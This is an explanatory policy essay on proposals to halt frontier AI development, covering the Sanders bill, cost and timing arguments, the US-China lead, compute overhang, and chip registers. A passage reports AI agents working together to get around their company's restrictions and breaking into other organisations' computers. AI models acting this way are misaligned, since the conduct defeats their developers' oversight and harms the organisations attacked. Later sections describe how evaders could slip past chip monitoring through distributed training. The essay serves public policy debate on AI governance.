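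The pause in the House bill applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new secretary for AI would adjust every year. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in about three days. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on sale could presumably stay on sale unchanged. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

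Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

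This bill would start the halt before the institution that manages it exists. That gives everyone who wants to resume a reason to build the institution quickly, but it also gives whoever controls the department great power over how long the pause lasts. An administration hostile to AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one friendly to the industry could end it by hiring fast and writing lenient rules. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements, work with allies and use tools such as export controls, but none of these would make other countries stop when America did. A long American pause would probably use up the country's lead of about eight months before a treaty existed.

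### The argument against waiting

The first argument for halting soon is that the warning that others would wait for may never come. Barnett and Scher note that even if it does, it may not produce agreement, because evidence that convinces some people leaves others unmoved.

Events in the summer of 2026 support the case for halting soon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all acknowledged that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In one case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders thought these incidents justified an immediate pause, but President Trump kept resisting calls for more oversight. If such incidents are not enough to prompt a halt, governments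 must be waiting for something worse, and they may not be able to recover from it.

The means of halting also become less effective over time. MIRI considers control of chips promising because the supply chain is brittle, and expects such control to become much less promising if the chain expands. Countries may learn to make their own chips, and algorithmic progress may reduce the number they need. Barnett and Scher ask which developments would be points of no return. Preparation can slow some of this decline, for example by tracking chips and protecting model weights from theft. The decline is therefore mainly a reason not to wait unprepared, and applies to waiting with the means ready only if they weaken faster than governments can maintain them.

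Having the means to halt could become an excuse for delay. Sanders's office makes a similar charge against Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all said they would stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous. The office claims that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks that summer, so the claim goes too far. But each company judges for itself whether the danger has arrived, and it loses money if it decides that it has.

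A government with a standby halt could behave the same way. Officials facing calls to stop could answer that they have a plan and are watching closely. They could always find some part of the plan to improve before using it. As AI approached an agreed threshold, companies would lobby to raise it, and voters who might have demanded a halt could accept a promise to halt later.

The claim that readiness would delay a halt is a prediction about politics, and there is little evidence for it. Readiness can delay a halt only if one would otherwise have happened, and MIRI's team asked for the off switch first because it saw too little political will for a halt. Lawmakers who fear delay could write the threshold for halting into law and require a public vote to change it.

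### How much the timing matters

A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose that each year there is a chance w of a warning that governments act on, and a chance h that the opportunity disappears, because disaster strikes or a halt becomes impossible. The chance that the warning comes first is

f = w / (w + h).

If w and h are both 10%, f is one half. If preparation cuts h to 5%, f rises to two thirds. The figures here and below are invented.

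Now let d be the chance that development leads to disaster without a halt, H the harm from that disaster, and K the cost of a halt. Halting now is worth d × H − K. Waiting is worth d × f × (H − K), because governments then pay for a halt only if the danger is real and the warning comes in time. Halting now is better if

d × (1 − f) × H > (1 − d × f) × K.

The table gives how many times greater the harm must be than the cost of a halt before halting now is the better choice.

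| Chance of disaster without a halt | Warning comes in time 2 times in 3 | Warning comes in time 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | 191 |
| 50% | 4 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Anyone who counts human extinction as the harm will probably think it more than 191 times as bad as a halt, and so will want to halt now even at a 5% risk. But the calculation favours halting now by assuming that a halt ordered today would work as well as one ordered after years of preparation. It also assumes that governments that wait never halt by mistake, which favours waiting.

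### The reply from those who would wait

People who would rather wait think the evidence does not yet justify the downsides of a halt, and the Institute for Progress's doubts about the employees' claims support their view. Barnett and colleagues accept that restrictions would slow some of AI's benefits, and critics of the bill warn that slowing American development could make the country less competitive. Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. But a halt would achieve that reduction only if researchers used the year well, and an American halt might just give a rival a year to advance.

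A halt also lacks a majority in Congress. The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers have struggled to agree even on milder rules. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) reports that half of American adults say development should be paused, but that support has not turned into votes for a bill. The bill's supporters see the lack of a majority as a reason to campaign, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause at the top of their agenda from day one.

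A premature halt could also discredit the idea of halting. If governments stopped training for a year and nothing terrible happened, nobody could tell whether the halt had prevented a disaster. Companies would count their losses, and Congress would be slower to act when the danger was clearer. A halt that let some training continue would be worse, because opponents could cite it as proof that halts do not work. Frazier warns that lawmakers who want emergency kill switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. A hurried halt on training could have the same gaps.

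The same worry can count against waiting, because governments that never test a halt may discover its faults only when they need it most. Barnett and Scher's levels could reduce both risks, since a government could impose a mild limit early, learn from it, and lose less if the alarm proved false.

### Premises both sides accept

Both sides think AI development could become too dangerous to continue, and that the world has no reliable way to stop it today. Neither expects a company to stop for long while its competitors carry on. Both want people to keep useful AI, and even the bill's pause targets new and modified systems.

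They also agree that America cannot solve the problem alone, and any deal with other countries depends on checking what those countries are doing. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon, because delay will make it harder and governments would need it whether they planned to halt next year or only after a warning.

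## The case against building the means to halt

Opponents of a halt do not want governments to start that tracking or build anything else that would make a halt easier to order. Many of them doubt that advanced AI is especially dangerous. But their objections are mostly about what officials, companies and other countries would do once a halt became possible, so people who do think AI is dangerous can share them.

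### What readiness costs and what a halt costs

Readiness costs money every year, even if nobody ever orders a halt. A halt costs far more, but only if somebody orders one.

The published cost estimates for readiness are small, but they cover only expertise and prototypes, not a worldwide register of chips or inspectors in every large data centre. The Institute for Progress wants $84 million a year for CAISI, which would pay for a staff of 184. The institute calls this a minimum, and expects that recognising when to slow AI research and managing the response would take substantially more. A single rack of the newest AI hardware can cost over $3 million, and a good cluster for testing verification methods might cost tens of millions. A shortage of experts may be a tighter limit than money, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification.

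Companies would also pay. Anthropic's new measures to stop Chinese developers from copying its models may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. For every $10 billion of revenue, that is $500 million to $700 million a year, six to eight times CAISI's proposed budget. Anthropic has its own reasons for accepting this cost, but extending the American lead is also part of the Institute for Progress's programme.

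Estimates of what a halt would cost are rarer and rest on more assumptions. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops its models along the path it would have followed anyway. If safety research is as productive as his baseline assumes, 7.5 months of it deprives customers of 4.1% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. If regulators have to plan for much less productive research, the loss rises to 13%, and customers get nothing for the first two years. In return, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. His percentages leave out company profits, jobs and any delays to medical discoveries. The modelled halt is also harsher for customers than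 most proposed halts, which would leave existing products on sale.

Businesses worry more about losing the products they already use. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that switching off a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Small firms would be more exposed, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. This is a risk of an emergency shutdown, and a halt on training would avoid most of it. Barlet also thinks clear rules could make businesses more willing to adopt AI, because uncertainty often deters them more than regulation does.

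### Powers that outlast the emergency

A government that can stop AI development can also stop a company it dislikes, and governments are slow to give up emergency powers. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 40 years later.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this worry to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he doubts that officials could use such a law quickly enough to stop a real intrusion, and thinks they are "far more likely" to misuse it. He also sees a danger to free speech, because AI systems carry information. A proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed in 2010 partly because of free speech concerns, and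 partly because critics feared central control would create a single point of failure.

Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This could happen, particularly if the standard is poor. But competition also pushes companies to spend on better models instead of better control, and it did not prevent the break-ins of summer 2026. Firms that use AI also seem to prepare little without a requirement. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent. The figure is only suggestive, because Kiteworks sells security products and surveyed users of AI, not developers.

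Preparation could also protect the companies that already lead. A halt on training would keep their models at the top of the market by barring newcomers from overtaking them. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies, sign contracts with them, and include plans for keeping AI companies commercially viable in its guidelines. Officials would learn a lot this way, but they would come to depend on the companies they might have to stop.

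Some designs are easier to abuse than others. Lifland and colleagues admit that their preferred option, a cap on each company's risk, depends on subjective judgements and so leaves more room for "government malice and/or incompetence". Officials would find it harder to misuse a compute limit to target one company, but compute is a cruder guide to which work is dangerous.

The main reply is that governments can also abuse powers they did not prepare in advance. The American government restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, although Congress had passed no kill-switch law. If lawmakers write a power into law beforehand, they can include an expiry date, a published threshold for using it and a right of appeal. These limits help only if courts enforce them, and they do little to prevent abuse of monitoring, which runs every day. Officials could misuse a chip register or information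 from data centre inspections without declaring an emergency.

### The lead over China

Thierer cites commercial drones as a warning. The United States demanded years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. He expects AI regulation to put American companies at a similar disadvantage, because American law does not bind Chinese developers.

Politicians of both parties have argued that the United States must not fall behind China on AI. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", and Senator Chuck Schumer has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere, according to Lawfare. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American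 chips*. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

If Chinese developers kept advancing at full speed, an American halt of six or seven months would use up the lead. Lifland and colleagues think Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Much of the learning happens through distillation, which is training one model to imitate another's outputs. The Hindustan Times, for example, describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

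Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long a halted leader would stay ahead. Before the halt, the follower keeps pace with the leader, partly by copying and partly through its own research. When the leader stops, the follower's own research goes on at the same speed, but copying slows down, because each month it closes a fixed share of a shrinking gap. If L is the lead in months, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt, the time it needs to catch up is

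T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a lead of six months, the formula gives these times.

| Share of the follower's progress from copying | Months until it catches a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 50% | 8.3 |
| 80% | 12.1 |
| 90% | 15.4 |

Gan's model does not confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year, because he used that estimate to infer that copying supplies about 80% of China's progress. The Institute for Progress started from compute instead, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. Top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and the institute estimates that distillation closes half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce America's lead but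 probably not eliminate it.

Chinese companies have also made up for scarce chips with better algorithms and engineering, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so copying does not explain all of their progress. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has reportedly banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can close the gap but makes it hard to pull ahead (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase).

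American efforts to stop the copying could lengthen the lead, but a rival that copies less also loses less when the leader stops. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it does not expect that to last. Together with tighter rules on renting chips, such measures could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. By Gan's formula, a nine-month lead over a rival that gets half its progress from copying lasts 12.5 months, hardly longer than a six-month lead over one that gets 80%.

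Opponents can also cite another result from Gan's model. If the follower races on, a monthly ceiling on risk or a nine-month lag on the models used for research makes the leader's own programme safer but raises the risk to the world, because both rules slow the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage, when the follower can draw level. A full one-year pause by the leader does better, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause. These reductions depend on the first country to finish somehow ending the danger from the other. If both programmes run to completion regardless, even a two-year joint pause leaves the chance at 79%.

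Nobody has said how large a lead would make a halt acceptable. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of the people she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough, and she infers from their policies that they always want a larger one. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. The China objection is strongest against America halting alone, and it gives much less reason to oppose better verification, which a joint halt would need.

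### Chips that pile up

A halt on training could still let companies buy chips. Suppose a company needs 100 days to train its best model on all its chips, and its compute grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, roughly OpenAI's rate according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The government halts training for two years but lets the company keep buying chips to serve customers. When the halt ends, the company has 4.8 times as much compute, so it can repeat the old training run in 21 days or spend 100 days on one nearly five times as large. If better methods have also halved the compute needed each year (an invented figure), the larger run is equivalent to one with 19 times the old run's compute.

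The computing power that builds up during a halt is called compute overhang. Without the halt, a company would probably have trained one or more models of intermediate size and seen how each misbehaved. After the halt, it can skip those models, which leaves people less time to react to the model that follows.

Under the growth rates in Gan's papers, a halt could lose much of its delay to overhang. He assumes that a company's compute doubles every six months, that research runs twice as fast on four times the compute, and that progress from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. A one-year pause at the start would leave the company with four times the compute. If it then returned to full speed, it would make the same progress in about 11 months, so the pause would delay AI that beats the top experts by only about five months.

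Governments could stop chips from piling up by limiting production, as one of the plans from Barnett and colleagues would. But customers need those chips too, so this would make a halt more expensive. A gradual restart would hurt customers less. Under Gan's assumptions, a company that starts a year late can follow its original path by using one eighth of its compute for research instead of half, which leaves the rest for customers and safety work. Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar limit, a cap that could rise over time on the capability of the AI that companies may use for research. Somebody would have to enforce these limits after the halt ended, which gives people like Thierer more reason to worry about powers that never expire.

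The size of the jump is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies the central question as whether a developer that resumes large training runs returns to its old rate of progress or catches up with where it would have been. History is mildly reassuring. According to *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, such catch-up is uncommon. Land speed records caught up partially and briefly, and the American navy between the world wars may have done something similar. But the post is about technologies on which people spent little effort during the interruption, whereas AI companies could keep buying chips throughout. They would probably buy fewer if they could not train new models, and Epoch AI expects longer construction times to slow the growth of computing clusters anyway.

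### Stockpiles and secret projects

Companies and governments could also react before any halt begins. A company that expects a limit on new chips has a reason to buy early. If it expects a ban on large training runs, it can rush to finish one and keep the model. A government that expects inspections could hide chips beforehand.

Export controls are the closest real example, though they show how people respond to actual restrictions, not to preparation for them. Chinese developers have obtained American chips through smuggling and foreign cloud providers, according to ChinaTalk. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, and that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. So the controls have encouraged evasion and substitution, but also seem to have slowed some companies.

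Preparation may not add much to the hoarding, because AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to buy chips as fast as they can. Governments could also make hoarding less rewarding by starting the register before announcing any limit and applying the limit to all of a company's chips, whenever it bought them. The Institute for Progress wants officials to monitor where American chips are sold and intelligence agencies to track foreign compute much as they track nuclear weapons material.

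A hidden stockpile matters most during a joint halt, because it shortens the breakout time. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Even a follower with an ordinary supply of chips would catch up sooner if its compute kept growing during the halt. It would need 8.6 months if it started cheating after one year, and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would therefore catch one that began at the start of the halt in time, but not one that began a year later.

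With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, while doubling it makes the agreement fail from the start. These dates depend on national payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but supporters of preparation can cite them in reply, since cheaper monitoring is one of the things they want to develop in advance. The breakout time would shrink much more slowly if governments also stopped each country's compute from growing during the halt.

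## How governments could lose the ability to halt AI development

A halt gets harder to keep as each side's compute grows, and it may also become impossible to start. The case for preparing now depends on this, because if governments could build the means to halt just as easily in five years, they could save the money and wait. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they may not have that option. He works at MIRI and favours a halt, but people who oppose one today can still ask his question of whether major governments could still restrain frontier AI development if they came to believe it was unacceptably dangerous.

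In the halt Barnett has in mind, states would limit the compute of any training run, consolidate all large clusters of chips, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and check on one another. People could go on using today's models, because he does not count them as catastrophically dangerous. By his definition, a model is dangerous in this way if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help someone build a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

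### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes fifteen developments that would make a halt harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups and grades each development by how easy it would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Evaders defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; governments lose track of new chip production | |
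| Training limits | | Developers train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | Methods keep improving; new kinds of AI need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one that can run and copy itself gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody credibly threatens violators | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between states, or they go to war | |

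The reversible failures all involve hardware or politics. If evaders learn to fool the monitoring, governments can switch chips off instead and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, although nobody could then use those chips. A state that refuses inspections may later accept them. Barnett gives the example of the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

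The failures that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software. Researchers cannot unlearn a better training method, and once copies of a model exist, nobody can be sure of recalling them all.

Barnett also maps how one failure leads to another. Eight of the failures, including a refusal to admit inspectors, can directly cause the development of a dangerous model. A reversible failure can therefore have an irreversible result if it lasts long enough for someone to train such a model.

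### How better methods wear down a compute limit

Suppose training a model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example, each rated at 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would finish in about 145 days.

If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of 3 each year, the requirement falls by a factor of 9 in two years. About 11,000 chips could then reach that capability in 145 days. If the yearly cut is a factor of 60, the requirement falls by a factor of 3,600 in two years, and 28 chips are enough. Inspectors could find a building with 11,000 chips, but 28 would fit in a small office.

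A legal limit, such as the 10^25 operations in the House version of the Sanders bill, loses effect at the same rate. If the computation needed to train the model in this example fell 3-fold each year, the model would drop below an unchanged threshold after about three and a half years. If it fell 60-fold each year, this would happen in less than 12 months, before the first yearly adjustment was due.

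The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of AI capability, he measured how fast the lowest training compute that any model had used to reach that score fell.

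Scher also measured a different quantity than Ho did. Scher's measure, catch-up progress, is how quickly others can match a model's ability with less compute once somebody has built it. Followers have advantages over the first developer because they know the goal is reachable and can train on the stronger model's outputs.

The data are thin as well. In Scher's full post on LessWrong, the yearly cut ranges from about 2-fold at one score to about 30,000-fold at another. The figure of 60 is a weighted average of these results on a logarithmic scale, with weights Scher chose himself. Without the score that gave 30,000, the average would be about 25. The median is 16, and Scher forecast 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

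Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the result was largely due to two models whose developers had used compute wastefully. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44 instead of 60, with the median unchanged, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. But he agrees that 3 is too low for catch-up, and his own forecast for one model implied about a 13-fold cut in a year.

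Ho has also revised his view. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess is that AI methods become 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He suspects that much of this gain comes from better training data, because the algorithms haven't changed enough to explain it. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs look fairly similar.

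Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. Their small training runs accounted for a gain of less than 100 times between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000 times implied by Ho's 2024 paper. Much of the rest seems to appear only in larger runs, because newer designs make better use of extra compute. Ho calculates that their results imply a cut of about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, though their experiments stopped at 10^18. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates 1.6 times a year, or about 2.2 with better use of data, from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

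*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combines four estimates and puts the efficiency gain at a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The paper is mainly about how quickly it gets cheaper to run a model of fixed ability, so the figure is only a rough guide to training.

The next table applies these rates to the 100,000-chip run. The last column uses a limit from a treaty that MIRI's team has drafted, under which owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does about 10^15 operations a second.

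| Source of the rate | Yearly cut in compute | Chips needed after two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 times | 21,000 | 11 |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 times | 11,000 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 1,000 | 3.8 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 390 | 3.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 28 | 2.1 |

How fast evaders would progress during a halt depends on when it begins, because fast catch-up requires a stronger model to copy. If governments stop training before anyone has built a dangerous model, evaders would have to develop one without a model to copy. They would also gain less from methods that only help with more compute, so the lower rates of progress are more plausible. If a company has already built a dangerous model, evaders may be able to learn from its outputs, which makes the higher rates more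 plausible.

Even the lower rates would eventually undo a fixed limit. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research for a halt to last more than a few months. He sees an advantage in how few people can advance the frontier, because a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of secret laboratories.

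### Training across many small sites

A limit on cluster size works because developers usually train a large model in one place, where the chips constantly exchange results over very fast links. Newer methods let separate sites work on different parts of the data and exchange results much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that these methods cut the traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. Developers can use them to link several clusters, and volunteers can use them to pool their machines. Barnett cites a 2026 paper on training a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, among participants who did not have to trust one another. That model is still much smaller than a frontier model.

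MIRI's draft treaty already banned this kind of training above the limit, but the ban would have been hard to enforce. An evader could spread thousands of chips across small sites, each below the registration limit. If inspectors found one of these sites, its owner could claim it was an ordinary small cluster.

MIRI has since added a second limit, which would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader using chips with more memory than an H100 could therefore put fewer of them at each site. According to MIRI's simulations, the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. The evader would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks inspectors or a whistleblower would almost certainly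 expose such a project.

That conclusion depends on how many chips the evader needs. At 16 chips per site, a run on 100,000 chips needs at least 6,250 sites. If better methods have cut the requirement to 11,000 chips, it needs about 700 sites. At 1,000 chips it needs 63, and at 28 it needs 2. The memory limit and the inefficiency of training over slow connections would raise these numbers, but neither would make it hard to hide a handful of sites.

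Barnett suggests other responses, such as lowering the size above which people must register a cluster, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. But a lower limit would bring more ordinary owners under the rules, and a competent evader might disguise the traffic.

### When the dangerous model already exists

A trained model runs on only a few chips, so a halt that began after someone had trained a dangerous model would have to cover inference even on small clusters.

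A model that can automate AI research would make AI development harder to halt, because each better training method its copies found would lower the compute needed for the next model. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve less, because the model could do much of their work.

Researchers disagree about whether such research could keep speeding up without more chips. Tadepalli varied the uncertain inputs to his model 200,000 times, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the runs. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. Ho thinks such an acceleration is less likely than he used to, since many gains seem to need larger training runs. If research can keep accelerating without more chips, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming very powerful very quickly, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation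 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

Governments could order a developer to delete a model, but nobody knows how to prove that the developer has done so. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the weights across many chips and save the model repeatedly. Tamper-proof logs might record these copies, but someone could still extract the weights by measuring the hardware as it runs, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider.

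A company that had deleted every copy of a model's weights could not prove it to a foreign government. That government would have to assume a copy might survive, and a rival with a hidden copy could break the agreement almost immediately. Barnett thinks governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and watch for stolen weights, and he accepts that someone may already have stolen them. If the developer had published the weights, stopping people from running the model could be effectively impossible.

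People may not notice when this line has been crossed. Barnett's definition covers a model that substantially helps to develop dangerous successors, and there is no agreed test for whether a model does this. A model that helps with research also looks less alarming than one that can design a weapon, and companies have strong reasons to build it.

### Whether the window is closing

The evidence on hardware is mixed. Using data from Epoch AI and a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues, Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI chips, measured by performance, and that most chips are in the United States. A small number of factories still make virtually all of the most advanced chips. Barnett thinks a simpler way of making them is unlikely to appear soon, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

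But the number of chips outside the large centres is growing, and evaders need a certain number of chips, regardless of the world total. Barnett points to rapid growth in smaller countries, to American approval in May 2026 for ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and to smuggling. In March 2026, CNN reported that the co-founder of a technology company had been charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, that would be 50,000 chips, more than four times the 11,000 in the example above. Even if the large data centres keep their share of the world's chips, governments could lose track of as many as evaders need.

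Researchers outside MIRI also worry that compute limits could become less effective over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through chips. It adds that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. A developer could therefore make a model more dangerous without coming near a limit on large training runs.

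Barnett's paper is weaker on timing. He explains how governments could lose control, but he does not estimate how likely each failure is or when it might happen, and the grades are his own judgement. He also admits that nobody can identify a point of no return, because nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early.

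That advice would be the same whether governments had ten years left to act or had already lost the ability to halt development. It works best for cheap measures, such as keeping records of chip sales, which are worth having even if the danger is far off. It is weaker for expensive or intrusive measures, which would be wasted if governments had already lost that ability and premature if they would keep it for many more years.

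Part of the timing can be estimated. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size at which training runs become too small for governments to police. If that size is 16 chips, the rates in the table above imply that a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would reach it in 2 to 11 years. A more capable model would take longer. Nobody yet knows how capable a model has to be before it is dangerous.

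Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation: tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips do, following AI capabilities more closely, and building trust with China. These would help governments halt training before someone built a dangerous model, but they would not slow the improvement of methods in the meantime or stop a company from building that model while governments waited. Governments that waited too long could have a working chip register and trained inspectors and still have no way to deal with a model that runs on a few chips.

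## Finding, registering and consolidating AI chips

A government that wants a chip register would start with the companies that make the chips, because there are few of them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors inside them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. The paper contains the treaty MIRI's team has drafted and a plan for finding the world's AI chips and gathering them where governments could enforce a halt.

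### Building the register

Officials would collect the past few years of sales records from chip designers, including China's Huawei, and from companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build chips into servers. Owners would have to declare their clusters, giving the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. Comparing the two lists shows how many chips nobody has accounted for:

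missing chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips certified as destroyed.

Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner cannot remove chips from the count by reporting them broken and then keep them. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium.

Small errors in this sum matter. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. If the register missed 1% of that, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would be unaccounted for, twice as many as in the earlier example of a frontier training run.

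Public estimates are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI bases its estimates on financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Its estimate for the chips that Google designs itself ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That 1.4 million difference is enough for 14 clusters of the size in the example. A government that can demand the actual sales records would make far more accurate estimates.

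Officials would also have to follow chips between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million chips were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to go into service. On that assumption, a fifth of all chips ever sold were then in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation. Under the draft treaty, monitors would track each new chip from production to installation, and owners would give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

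### Owners, renters and countries

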